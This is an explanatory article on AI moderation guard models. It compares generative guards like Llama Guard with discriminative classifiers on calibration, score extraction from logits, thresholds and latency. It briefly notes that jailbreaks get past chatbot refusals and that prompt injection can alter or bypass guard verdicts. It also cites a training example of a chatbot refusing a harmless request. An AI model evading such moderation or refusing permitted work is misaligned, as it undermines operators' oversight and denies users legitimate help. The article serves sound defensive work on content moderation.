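# Generative guard models and discriminative classifiers for LLM moderation: latency, calibration and the use of softmax scores

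## What is a guard model, and what do "generative" and "discriminative" mean here?

A guard model labels a prompt or response as safe or unsafe. Operators use it to moderate another model, usually a chatbot. It can check a message before the chatbot receives it, the answer before the user sees it, or both. Some guards write their verdict as a short piece of text, as a chatbot would, while others only give a number for each possible label. The choice between them affects how long a verdict takes and how useful the number behind it is to the operator.

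Developers already train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but this training sometimes fails, and users write jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around it). *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a guard can still block harmful content after a jailbreak has worked on the chatbot. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which describes a moderation system built at OpenAI, gives commercial reasons too. Providers may want assurance that their models will not produce content their own policies forbid, and customers sometimes need tighter control for sensitive uses or to protect a brand.

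Checking only the input misses some harmful content. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) lists conversations that escalate slowly, role-play that drifts, and instructions hidden in web pages or documents that the user didn't write. It also describes a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer turns into a synthesis route several paragraphs in.

When a guard labels a message "unsafe", an operator can block it, route it elsewhere, log it or send it for review, according to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes the same developers' earlier input guard. Blocking needs only a yes or no, but a review queue works better with a score, because reviewers can then start with the worst cases.

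### Prompt classification and response classification

In prompt classification, the guard labels the user's message X by estimating p(Y | X), where Y is the label. In response classification, it labels the chatbot's response R, with the user's message as context, by estimating p(Y | X, R).

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) believed their paper, *Llama Guard*, was the first to treat classifying prompts and classifying responses as separate tasks. In one of their examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The prompt is safe, but the response is unsafe because it encourages a crime. When a chatbot refuses a request for arson techniques, the prompt is unsafe and the response is safe.

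A guard can score well on response classification by labelling the prompt and ignoring the response, because in typical training data nearly every harmful response is harmful from its first word. Lenin and colleagues tested for this with pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. A guard they had trained on typical data classified only 13.9% of the pairs correctly.

### From label scores to written verdicts and back

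Before guard models, platforms used classifiers built for human comments, such as Perspective API, which estimates how likely people are to see a comment as harmful. Markov and colleagues built a broader classifier and applied it to language-model traffic. They took a small GPT model and replaced its output layer, which normally predicts the next word, with eight classification heads. Each head is a small network that turns the model's internal representation of a text into a score for one category, such as violence or self-harm.

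Inan and colleagues, at Meta, argued in December 2023 that existing moderation tools were poorly suited to chatbots. None of the tools distinguished the user's text from the chatbot's. Each enforced one fixed policy, and developers, who had only API access, could not retrain them. Inan and colleagues instead treated moderation as an instruction for a language model to follow. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on inputs that contain a numbered list of unsafe categories, a conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user or the chatbot. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line. If it writes "unsafe", it lists the codes of the violated categories, such as O3, on a second line.

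The policy is part of the input, so an operator can change the categories without retraining the model. Given OpenAI's categories, Llama Guard performed nearly as well as OpenAI's moderation API on OpenAI's test set, and it outperformed the API when the input also included a few examples. But a guard that follows instructions may also follow an attacker's instructions, and Inan and colleagues warned that prompt injection could alter or bypass its verdicts.

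The design spread quickly. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) traces it through Aegis, ShieldGemma, WildGuard, MD-Judge and Granite Guardian, almost all of which have billions of parameters. Later models, including GuardReasoner, write out their reasoning before the verdict. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) dates to October 2025, reasons from a policy that the operator supplies.

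Meanwhile, classification heads have come back. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family with both designs. Qwen3Guard-Gen writes its labels, while Qwen3Guard-Stream uses heads to score each token (a word or piece of a word) of a response as it appears, so an operator can stop a harmful answer partway through. HaloGuard 2.0 works similarly, as do Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, whose weights are not public. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) argue that generating text is an inefficient way to moderate, since moderation is "at its core, a classification problem". They work at the company that makes GLiGuard, a small guard with a classification head, so they have an interest in that conclusion.

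*Shieldstral* (2026) describes a model that falls between the generative and discriminative types. The model receives a yes/no question about a text, and the operator compares its scores for "yes" and "no" after a single pass, before it generates an answer. Some operators prompt a general-purpose model to act as a judge instead of using a specialised guard. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers, including general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used in this way.

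| Design in use in 2026 | What it produces | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Generative guard | A written verdict, often with categories | Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard-Gen |
| Generative guard that reasons first | Reasoning, then a written verdict | GuardReasoner, gpt-oss-safeguard |
| Single-pass yes/no guard | A score from "yes" and "no", with no text written | Shieldstral |
| Discriminative classifier | A score for each label, from a classification head | GLiGuard, Qwen3Guard-Stream, HaloGuard 2.0 |
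| General-purpose model as judge | Whatever verdict format the prompt requests | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

This division is different from the one between decoders and encoders, though the two are easily confused. A decoder processes each token using only the text up to that point, while an encoder uses the whole text. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) classifies 14 open guards as 11 decoders and three encoders. A decoder can produce its verdict through a classification head instead of generating it as text. OpenAI's 2022 model and Qwen3Guard-Stream both work this way, so they are discriminative classifiers in the sense of the table.

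### The two senses of "generative"

In writing about guards, "generative" means that the model generates its verdict as text. Statisticians use the word differently. For them, a generative classifier models what the text of each class looks like, p(text | label), and how common each class is, p(label). It then works back to the label with Bayes' rule:

p(unsafe | text) = p(text | unsafe) p(unsafe) / [p(text | unsafe) p(unsafe) + p(text | safe) p(safe)]

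Suppose one message in ten is unsafe, and a particular message is 20 times as probable among unsafe messages as among safe ones. The odds that it is unsafe are 20 × 1/9, or about 2.2 to 1, which is a probability of 0.69. A discriminative classifier estimates this probability, p(label | text), directly, without these steps.

Llama Guard is discriminative by this definition, because it takes in a text and estimates the probability of the next token, which is a label. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about existing guards in general. The way these guards are trained also supports it. When Na trains a generative guard to give a verdict without reasoning, only the verdict counts towards the training loss, so the guard learns which label should follow a message and is not rewarded for predicting the message itself. The underlying language model did learn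 to predict text in pretraining, but that text was not sorted by safety label. Some guards are generative in the statistician's sense, such as LLaDA-Guard, built by Lek and colleagues, which compares how well each label explains the text. "Class-conditional guard" is a less confusing name for these.

This matters when people apply results from statistics to guard models. Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, compared logistic regression, which is discriminative, with naive Bayes, which is generative. They found that discriminative learning has the lower error once there is enough data, but that the generative classifier may approach its own, higher error limit with much less data. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, revisited the question for transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and found that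 the pattern varies with the architecture and the training method. Llama Guard and a guard with a classification head both estimate p(label | text), so both are discriminative in this sense, and these results don't imply that Llama Guard needs less training data.

### From logits to decisions

Both designs start from raw numbers called logits. A language model assigns a logit to every token in its vocabulary at each step, and a classification head assigns one to each label. Logits can be of any size, positive or negative. Softmax turns a set of them into probabilities that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

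p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If a head gives "unsafe" a logit of 2.0 and "safe" a logit of 0.5, softmax gives "unsafe" a probability of e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^0.5), or 0.82. Only the gap between the two logits matters, so logits of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same probability. Softmax probabilities sum to 1, so one label's probability can rise only if another's falls. This is wrong for harm categories, since a text can be both violent and hateful. GLiGuard uses the sigmoid function for these categories, which converts each logit into a probability independently.

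To turn the score into a decision, the operator flags every case that scores at or above a threshold. Shieldstral uses a threshold of 0.5, as does GLiGuard for harm categories. HaloGuard 2.0 scores every token, so its rule is more complex. It flags a response when one token reaches 0.975 or two in a row reach 0.70, so that it can catch both a very short harmful answer and a gradual drift.

Raising a threshold can only reduce the number of flags, and it usually removes correct and mistaken ones together. To see what an operator gains and loses, take 1,000 prompts, 100 of them unsafe, and a guard that produces these counts:

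| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe prompts | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

- Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of unsafe prompts that the guard flags: 80/100, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of safe prompts that it flags: 45/900, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are in fact unsafe: 80/125, or 64%.
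- F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is 0.71. It is low if either of the two is low.

Plain accuracy is less useful. This guard labels 93.5% of the prompts correctly, but a guard that never flagged anything would get 90%.

Precision and F1 also depend on how common unsafe prompts are. When Markov and colleagues sampled OpenAI's production traffic at random, only 3.4% of the samples had any undesired content. If 34 of every 1,000 prompts were unsafe, instead of 100, a guard with the same recall and false-positive rate would flag about 27 unsafe prompts and 48 safe ones. Its precision would fall from 64% to 36%.

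Harsh and colleagues' results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard show how much these figures can depend on the cut-off. The model has a middle label, "controversial". Counting it as unsafe gives 84% recall and 69% precision. Counting it as safe gives 47% recall and 89% precision. The false-positive rates, calculated from their counts, are about 46% and 7% respectively. F1 is higher when "controversial" counts as unsafe (0.76 against 0.61), even though the model then flags nearly half of the safe texts. Some of those flags may not be mistakes, since all the safe texts come from a dataset whose labels are based on an automated toxicity score.

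### Decisions, ranking and probabilities

Recall, precision and similar metrics measure whether a guard's decisions are right at one threshold, not how well it ranks prompts, that is, whether it gives unsafe prompts higher scores than safe ones. For example, two guards could both produce the table of counts above at a threshold of 0.5 but score the 125 flagged prompts differently. Guard A gives them all 0.99, while guard B gives the 80 unsafe ones more than 0.8 and the 45 safe ones less than 0.7. Raising guard B's threshold to 0.75 would remove all 45 false alarms without missing any more unsafe prompts, but no threshold can do this for guard A because its flagged prompts all have the same score.

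A guard can rank prompts well and still give inaccurate probabilities. Halving all of guard B's scores, for example, would keep their order but change every probability. Only 64% of the prompts that guard A scored at 0.99 are unsafe, so that score is far too high. Liu and colleagues found that WildGuard reached an F1 of 92.8% on a set of jailbreak prompts, even though its confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 34.9 percentage points on average. An operator who only blocks what WildGuard labels harmful might never notice, but one who sends uncertain cases to a human reviewer would be using badly inaccurate scores to choose them.

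## How is a score read from a written verdict, and how does it differ from a classifier's output?

A generative guard writes its verdict in words, but an operator needs a number to sort a review queue or adjust a threshold. The operator can get that number from the probabilities the model computes for every possible next token, including "safe" and "unsafe". If the operator reads the right tokens at the right position, the score comes from the same arithmetic as a two-class classification head's score.

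### What the guards write

A generative guard's output is a label block, a short piece of text in a fixed format. The token that carries the decision is the verdict token. Four widely used guards have quite different label blocks:

| Guard | Label block for an unsafe case | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | `unsafe`, then a category code such as `O3` on the next line | safe, unsafe |
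| ShieldGemma | `Yes` | Yes, No |
| WildGuard | `Harmful request: yes`, `Response refusal: no`, `Harmful response: yes`, on three lines | yes or no in each field |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | A severity level, a harm category and, for responses, whether the chatbot refused | safe, controversial, unsafe |

"Safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens in the tokenizer that Inan and colleagues used for Llama Guard, so the probability of the first token can serve as the score. The category codes are harder to use this way because they appear only after "unsafe", so a text that Llama Guard labels safe gets no category scores. The probability of each code also depends on the tokens generated before it. To score a single category, Inan and colleagues listed only that category in the prompt and read the verdict, repeating this for every category. This works only if the verdict is not affected by harms missing from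 the list, so they removed the violated categories from some training prompts and changed the label to "safe".

*ShieldGemma* (2024), a report from a team at Google, describes a guard that normally receives one policy at a time, such as a ban on hate speech, and outputs a verdict on whether the text violates it. The team takes the highest score over all harms as the overall score. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) similarly applies Shieldstral to social media posts, making ten calls per post, one for each harm label. If every score is below 0.5, the post counts as safe. Otherwise, it gets the label with the highest score.

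The highest score can be lower than the probability that the text violates at least one policy. If two independent harms each have a probability of 0.4, the highest score is 0.4, but the chance that at least one is present is 0.64. False alarms also accumulate across questions. If each of ten questions wrongly flags 1% of safe posts, and the errors are independent, about 9.6% of safe posts will be flagged at least once.

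WildGuard gives three yes-or-no labels in one output. In one training example from *WildGuard* (2024), a user asks how to cut through the noise to find the truth, and the chatbot refuses for no good reason. The correct labels are "no" for a harmful request, "yes" for a refusal and "no" for a harmful response.

The guard writes these answers in order, so the score for a later field is conditional on earlier answers, which may have been uncertain. Suppose, leaving the refusal field aside, that the guard gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 for harmful request. For harmful response, it would give "yes" 0.7 after writing "yes" to the first field, but only 0.2 after writing "no". Normally the guard writes the more likely first answer, and the operator reads 0.7. Averaging over both first answers gives 0.55 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.2, or about 0.48, which is below a 0.5 threshold, while 0.7 is above it.

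### From a verdict token to a score

Just before a language model writes a token, it has condensed the text so far into a list of numbers, its last hidden state h. The output layer holds a list of weights w of the same length for every token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the product of the two:

z_token = w_token · h

Softmax over the whole vocabulary turns the logits into probabilities. The operator then keeps only the two verdict tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Liu and colleagues used this method for all the guards they tested, with "safe" and "unsafe", "harmful" and "unharmful", or "yes" and "no", depending on the guard. The softmax denominator is the same for both tokens, so it cancels out:

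score = p_unsafe / (p_unsafe + p_safe) = exp(z_unsafe) / [exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe)]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(z_unsafe) gives

score = 1 / [1 + exp(−(z_unsafe − z_safe))] = sigmoid(z_unsafe − z_safe)

Each logit is a product with the same h, so the difference is too:

score = sigmoid((w_unsafe − w_safe) · h)

This is logistic regression on the last hidden state, with w_unsafe − w_safe as its weights. A two-class softmax head reduces to the same form, usually with a constant added. An operator could delete the rest of Llama Guard's output layer, keep that one list of weights, and get identical scores from what would now be a discriminative classifier. (Some models compress their logits before softmax, and for them the relation is only approximately linear.)

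The score exceeds 0.5 exactly when "unsafe" has a higher logit than "safe", so a threshold of 0.5 gives the same verdict the guard writes when it always picks the likelier one. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *ShieldGemma* describes an implementation of this method that takes the logits of "Yes" and "No" at the final position, applies softmax to the pair, and by default passes any prompt that scores below 0.5.

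The arithmetic is the same, but training shapes the two designs' weights and hidden states differently. A head's training loss compares only the permitted labels, while a generative guard's loss covers the entire vocabulary, so the guard must also learn not to write anything else. Its training usually includes the category codes too. *ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) justifies its choice of a head by arguing that, with so large a vocabulary, a model needs strong instruction-following ability to produce exactly "safe" or "unsafe".

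Inan and colleagues asked the original Llama 2, without fine-tuning, for verdicts. It produced only malformed output, so they recorded its AUPRC, a measure of how well scores separate unsafe cases from safe ones, as zero. That zero reflects a failure to follow the format, since the two logits still existed and might have ranked the texts to some extent.

An operator can use a general-purpose model as a generative guard by prompting it for a verdict, without further training, because the model already has weights for "safe" and "unsafe" from pretraining. A new classification head starts with arbitrary weights, so it needs labelled examples to learn from.

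Most generative guards are large decoders, while many discriminative classifiers are small encoders. In the message "How do I kill a Python process?", an encoder uses the whole question to represent the word "kill", whereas a decoder uses only the words up to that point. The decoder's verdict can still take the whole question into account because it comes at the end.

After the verdict token, a generative guard may also write category codes or an explanation. This text cannot change the verdict's score, so an operator who needs only the score can stop generation at the verdict token to save time. Reasoning written before the verdict can change the score, because it becomes part of the text that h summarises.

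### The probability left over

Suppose a guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.60 and "safe" 0.11, and all other tokens share the remaining 0.29. The verdict-token score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.11), or about 0.845. This score omits the 0.29, which may have been informative.

Some of the remaining probability may belong to other spellings of the same verdict, such as "Unsafe" with a capital letter. Some may belong to the opening of a refusal or of an answer to the user's question, which would suggest that the guard has stopped acting as a guard, as a prompt injection could cause it to do. Some may also belong to a line break, in which case the verdict comes one position later and the operator is reading the score from the wrong position.

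Rescaling the two label probabilities to sum to 1 hides how much probability fell on other tokens. Probabilities of 0.0060 and 0.0011 also give 0.845, even though more than 99% of the probability lies elsewhere. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026), a study of Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, records the average total probability of the two label tokens in every run, and treats the run as a format failure rather than a result if that average is not close to 1. An operator could record the total for each message with almost no extra computation, and send messages with a low total to a second check. Software that forces the guard to choose between the permitted tokens hides a low total unless it saves the original probabilities first.

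The formula in *ShieldGemma* can take the missing probability into account:

score = [exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α] / [exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α]

LL is a token's log-probability, T is a temperature that makes scores more or less extreme, and α is a small constant that pulls the score towards 0.5, most strongly when "Yes" and "No" together have little probability. With T = 1 and α = 0.01, probabilities of 0.60 and 0.11 give 0.836, close to the original 0.845, but 0.0060 and 0.0011 give 0.59. The team used α = 0 and T = 1 for its published results, which makes the formula identical to plain rescaling.

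A classification head has no leftover probability. Its scores cover only the labels, so badly formatted input still produces a normal-looking score.

### Where extraction goes wrong

The most basic mistake is to read the score at the wrong token position. According to *Unread or Unenforced?*, Llama Guard 3 writes two newlines before its verdict, and WildGuard writes "Harmful request:" first. At WildGuard's first token, the two verdict labels have almost none of the probability. Rescaling their probabilities turns this noise into a number between 0 and 1 that looks like any other score.

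Reading a score also requires choosing which tokens to count. To a tokenizer, "yes", "Yes" and "yes" with a leading space are usually three different tokens, each with its own logit. *Unread or Unenforced?* uses the versions with a leading space because its two guards generate those. An operator can add up the probabilities of several spellings, though the score is then no longer a single linear function of h. If the tokenizer splits "unsafe" into pieces, the probability of the first piece alone is too high, since other words can start the same way. The correct probability is the product of the first piece's probability and that of each later piece, given the pieces before it. The meaning of "yes" also depends on the prompt. For ShieldGemma it means that the text violates the policy, but if the prompt asks "Is this safe?", a high probability of "yes" indicates safe text.

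A chat template is the fixed text that a model expects around its input, and using the wrong one can change the verdict itself. Llama Guard 3 comes with a template, but WildGuard does not, so *Unread or Unenforced?* uses the format from WildGuard's reference code. Both formats already include a token that marks the start of the text. Many tokenizers add another by default, which shifts every later token by one position.

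Commercial APIs may not return probabilities. For this reason, Inan and colleagues could not compute an AUPRC for GPT-4 or Microsoft's Azure moderation service in December 2023. Azure returned a whole number from 0 to 6 for each category, so they tried each cut-off and kept the one with the highest average precision on the dataset, which favours Azure. By July 2024, the ShieldGemma team could convert the log-probability of GPT-4's first token into a score.

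Other APIs return log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. Suppose "unsafe" has a probability of 0.98, the last token listed has 0.001, and "safe" is not listed. The probability of "safe" is then at most 0.001, so the score is between about 0.999 and 1. This is precise enough for a decision threshold of 0.5. But if the operator assigns missing tokens a probability of zero, all such cases score exactly 1 and cannot be ranked. When an API returns no probabilities, an operator can request the verdict repeatedly, using random sampling, and count how often it is "unsafe". Twenty calls give a score in steps of 0.05, at twenty times the cost of a single call.

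Rounding also creates ties. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format whose values just below 1 are about 0.004 apart, so 0.999 and 0.9999 both become 1. The format also rounds logits between 16 and 32 to multiples of 0.125. Guards often produce scores very close to 0 or 1, so many cases can end up with the same value. Calculating the two logits in 32-bit precision and storing their difference instead of the probability avoids most of these ties.

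Another mistake is to treat the probability that many tools return, which is the probability of the token the model wrote, as a risk score. If a guard writes "safe" with a probability of 0.98, that number measures confidence in the safe verdict. An operator who stores it as a risk score ranks this harmless message above one that the guard labelled "unsafe" with a probability of 0.70. For a safe verdict, the operator has to subtract the probability from 1 to get the risk score.

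### How TWGuard derived its scores

Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, made this conversion. At Chunghwa Telecom Laboratories, they fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on 16,267 prompts chosen to reflect how people write in Taiwan, including local slang and a mix of Mandarin and Taiwanese Hokkien. To calculate AUPRC, they took p, the probability of the first token the guard wrote, and scored each prompt as follows:

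- p if the token was "unsafe"
- 1 − p if the token was "safe"

Their formula does not rescale the probabilities of the two verdict tokens to sum to 1. This makes no difference when "safe" and "unsafe" share all the probability. Otherwise, the formula counts the leftover probability against whichever verdict the guard wrote, which moves the score towards 0.5. With 0.60 for "unsafe" and 0.11 for "safe", it gives 0.60, where rescaling gives 0.845. If the two are swapped, it gives 0.40, where rescaling gives 0.155. If the written token has a probability below 0.5, the score falls on the wrong side of 0.5. For example, "unsafe" at 0.45 scores 0.45, while "safe" at 0.45 scores 0.55.

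The position of the verdict is less clear. Chu and colleagues describe it as Llama Guard's first output token, but *Unread or Unenforced?* finds two newlines before it in Llama Guard 3. Both may be right, since the verdict would come first if the prompt already ended with those newlines. Anyone who repeats the work should check the position, because reading the score from the wrong token would distort AUPRC. Precision and recall would not change, as they depend only on the written verdict.

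TWGuard did much better than the original Llama Guard 3 on a test set of 665 prompts, a fifth of them unsafe. Recall rose from 56.4% to 94.0%, and the false-positive rate fell from 2.6% to 0.2%, or one safe prompt wrongly flagged. AUPRC rose from 0.654 to 0.970. Of these three measures, only AUPRC depends on how the team derived the scores.

### What to do with a third label

Qwen3Guard-Gen's middle label, "controversial", requires a further choice. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic, uses pattern matching to extract the severity level, category and refusal label from the guard's text. This produces decisions but no scores. To get a score, an operator has to decide how much "controversial" should count. Take two texts with these probabilities:

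- Text A: 0.30 unsafe, 0.50 controversial, 0.20 safe
- Text B: 0.45 unsafe, 0.05 controversial, 0.50 safe

| How "controversial" counts | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| As safe ("loose") | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| As unsafe ("strict") | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Not at all, with the other two rescaled | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| As half unsafe | 0.55 | 0.48 |

Text B gets the higher risk score under the loose rule, and text A under the other three. The choice of rule therefore affects the ranking of the texts as well as the size of their scores, and adjusting the threshold later cannot undo the change in ranking.

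Under a strict policy, which treats "controversial" as unsafe, the score can also disagree with the written label. If the probabilities are 0.40 for "safe", 0.35 for "controversial" and 0.25 for "unsafe", the guard writes "safe" and the text passes. But the probabilities of the other two labels add up to 0.60, so a score threshold of 0.5 would flag the text.

It is hard to say which rule is right because of how the Qwen Team created the middle label. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the team split its training data in half and trained two models on each half, one with extra safe examples and the other with extra unsafe ones. Each pair then labelled the half it had not seen, and texts on which the two models disagreed became "controversial". The label therefore marks borderline texts, whose classification depends on the mix of training examples. These texts are not necessarily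 moderately harmful, so there is no special reason to count the label as half unsafe.

The two modes also make Qwen3Guard's published averages higher than an operator should expect to achieve. On prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the 8-billion-parameter version has an F1 of 68.9% in strict mode and 82.8% in loose mode. On Nvidia's Aegis test set, strict mode does better, with 91.4% against 76.0% for loose. The Qwen Team's average of 90.0% over seven English prompt benchmarks uses the better mode for each one. With a single mode throughout, the average falls to 86.2% (strict) or 86.3% (loose), slightly below the 87.0% that the report gives for a competitor, PolyGuard. An operator can choose the mode that suits its policy, but only after testing it on its own labelled data.

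In Chu and colleagues' test, strict mode roughly tripled Qwen3Guard's false-positive rate on the Taiwanese prompts. Of its 21 false alarms, 18 were on political prompts, including a request for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president.

A model can also give its verdict as a number instead of a word. In *SelfGrader*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ask a model to grade how malicious a prompt is from 0 to 9, then average the grades, weighted by the probabilities of the ten digits. They use a second prompt to grade how benign the same text is. The final score is the average of the first grade and 9 minus the second, so grades of 7.2 for malice and 2.4 for benignness give (7.2 + 6.6) / 2 = 6.9.

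Zhang and colleagues prefer digits because nobody can list every word that might express danger or safety. This is a good reason for a general-purpose model, which might phrase its verdict in many ways, but it applies less to a guard trained to write one of two words. The method also needs two prompts per message and worked examples that show the model what each grade means.

### How a classifier produces its scores

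An encoder produces a hidden state for every token, and a classifier has to combine these into one, a step called pooling, before it can score the whole text. It may average them, use the state of a special token at the start, or learn how much weight to give each one. The guard in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) learns the weights, a method called attention pooling. It then calculates softmax(Wv + b), where v is the pooled state, W contains one row of weights for each of the two labels, and b is a pair of constants. If v has 768 numbers, a common size for small encoders, this head has only 1,538 parameters. A second head labels every token of the prompt as safe or unsafe, to indicate which words led to the decision.

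Adding a task to a classifier usually means adding a head. All the heads use the same encoder output, so the classifier scores every task in one pass. Unlike WildGuard's later fields, these scores don't depend on an earlier written answer.

Softmax scores sum to 1 across the labels, so a high score for one harm can push another below the threshold, even when sigmoid, which scores each label separately, would flag both. Suppose a threatening racist message gets logits of 2.0 for violence and 1.5 for hate. Sigmoid gives 0.88 and 0.82, both above a threshold of 0.5. Softmax over the two gives 0.62 and 0.38, so the message is no longer flagged as hateful. OpenAI's moderation API, as Inan and colleagues described it in 2023, returned a separate probability for each of eleven categories, along with a yes/no label for each and one for the whole text. An operator could therefore see how close a harmless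 text came to every category, which Llama Guard can show only with a separate call for each.

### Heads attached to decoders

A head can also use the hidden states of a decoder, including the chatbot itself. Xuan and colleagues attached a small network, ShieldHead, to the last layer of a chat model, alongside the output layer that predicts the next word. At each token, ShieldHead estimates whether the text so far is safe. For a verdict on a whole prompt or response, the operator uses the estimate at its last token.

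This relies on the chat model's hidden states already containing information about harm. In a preliminary test, Xuan and colleagues trained a classifier on the hidden state of the last token alone, and its average F1 was 76.7%, 2.6 points above Llama Guard's.

Training a head to score every token requires labels for every token, which are expensive to produce. Xuan and colleagues had labels only for whole texts, so they first gave each token the label of its text. These token labels are often wrong, because an unsafe answer contains many harmless words. During training, they kept a typical hidden state for each class, based on the tokens that ShieldHead classified most confidently, and gradually moved each token's label towards the class whose typical state was more similar to the token's own.

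On a test of 30 conversations with 2,694 hand-labelled tokens, the result had an F1 of 84.7%. The test is small, and because 65% of its tokens are unsafe, labelling every token unsafe would give an F1 of 78.6%. The gain is clearer in accuracy, which was 78.0% compared with 64.8% for labelling every token unsafe.

*A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which small classifiers reuse the calculations of a Llama 3.2 chat model with 3 billion parameters. The best one adds 35 million parameters and reached an F1 of 88.6% on WildGuard's test data, compared with 83.8% for an earlier method that uses the chat model's logits. These classifiers need access to the chat model's internals, and they have to be retrained for each new chat model because its hidden states are different.

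Qwen3Guard-Stream avoids that dependence by using its own decoder. It has separate heads for prompts and responses, and each gives a severity level and a harm category. All of them use softmax, so a higher score for one category leaves less for the others, whereas Llama Guard can list several categories for the same text. The training loss counts only the last token of a prompt, as in an ordinary classifier, but every token of a response.

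The Qwen Team generated the token labels automatically. They cut off each harmful response after every token and had several language models continue it. If Qwen3Guard-Gen labelled at least 85% of the continuations unsafe or controversial, a larger model then judged the fragment without considering what might follow. The first token to fail both tests marked the start of the harm, and every later token received the same label as the response. A high score on a late token therefore means the response has already become harmful, even if that token is harmless by itself. The labels also depend on Qwen3Guard-Gen's verdicts, so the discriminative version may have inherited some of the generative version's mistakes.

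## How long does each design take to reach a verdict?

The time a guard takes depends mainly on how many tokens it writes before the verdict, and less on its size. A generative guard that gives its verdict first can be nearly as quick as a classifier, because the verdict token's score, like a classification head's, comes from one pass over the input. A guard that reasons first can take more than ten times as long.

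### Prefill and decode

A decoder works in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes all the input tokens in parallel in a single pass and stores intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, which later tokens need. At the end of this pass, the model has the last hidden state and therefore the probabilities for the first output token.

In decode, the model writes the rest of its output one token at a time. These steps must run in sequence because each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Each step processes only the newest token because the model reuses the stored keys and values of earlier tokens (the key-value cache).

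The two phases put the most load on different parts of a GPU. For example, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, stored as 16 gigabytes of weights, might run on an NVIDIA A100. This GPU can do at most 312 trillion calculations per second and read about 2 terabytes per second from its memory. The model needs about two calculations per parameter for each token, or about 16 billion calculations per token.

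- Prefilling 512 tokens takes 8.2 trillion calculations, which is at least 26 ms of arithmetic. The GPU reads the weights once for all 512 tokens.
- One decode step takes only 0.05 ms of arithmetic, but the GPU still has to read all 16 gigabytes of weights, which takes 8 ms.

During decoding, the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time, and memory bandwidth limits the speed. An encoder, or a decoder with a classification head, skips this phase when it labels a complete text.

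For a generative guard, the total is roughly

latency = prefill time + (output tokens − 1) × time per token

The subtraction is there because prefill already yields the first token. People often leave it out, which makes little difference for long outputs but matters for a guard that writes only one token. With a prefill of 50 ms and 10 ms per token, the formula gives:

| What the guard writes | Decode steps | Total time |
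|---|---|---|
| A verdict token | 0 | 50 ms |
| A five-token label block | 4 | 90 ms |
| A 200-token rationale, then a verdict token | 200 | 2,050 ms |

If the five-token block starts with the verdict, the operator can act after 50 ms and ignore the rest. Some guards write fixed text first, such as WildGuard's "Harmful request:". The operator can append those words to the input, which makes the verdict the first output token. This works for WildGuard's first field, but the model still has to generate the earlier answers before it reaches the later fields.

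A generative guard read this way needs only prefill, and its remaining disadvantage is mostly its size. By parameter count, a guard with 8 billion parameters needs 20 times the arithmetic of an encoder with 400 million. The latency gap is usually smaller, because much of a small model's running time goes to fixed overheads, such as launching GPU operations.

### Measured times

*GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) timed single requests on an A100. (Its encoder is a different model from GLiGuard, although the paper also calls it GLiGuard.) The smallest version of the encoder, with 145 million parameters, took 19 ms. YuFeng-XGuard, an 8-billion-parameter generative guard that writes its verdict first, took 51 ms. It has 55 times as many parameters but took only 2.7 times as long. WildGuard, which is slightly smaller than YuFeng-XGuard but writes all three of its fields, took 744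 ms.

Zaratiana and colleagues also used an A100, with one text at a time and 16-bit precision, and varied the length of the input:

| Guard | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard (0.3B) | 26 ms | 32 ms | 73 ms |
| ShieldGemma (27B) | 85 ms | 138 ms | 314 ms |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (4B) | 421 ms | 428 ms | 454 ms |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (8B) | 426 ms | 428 ms | 486 ms |

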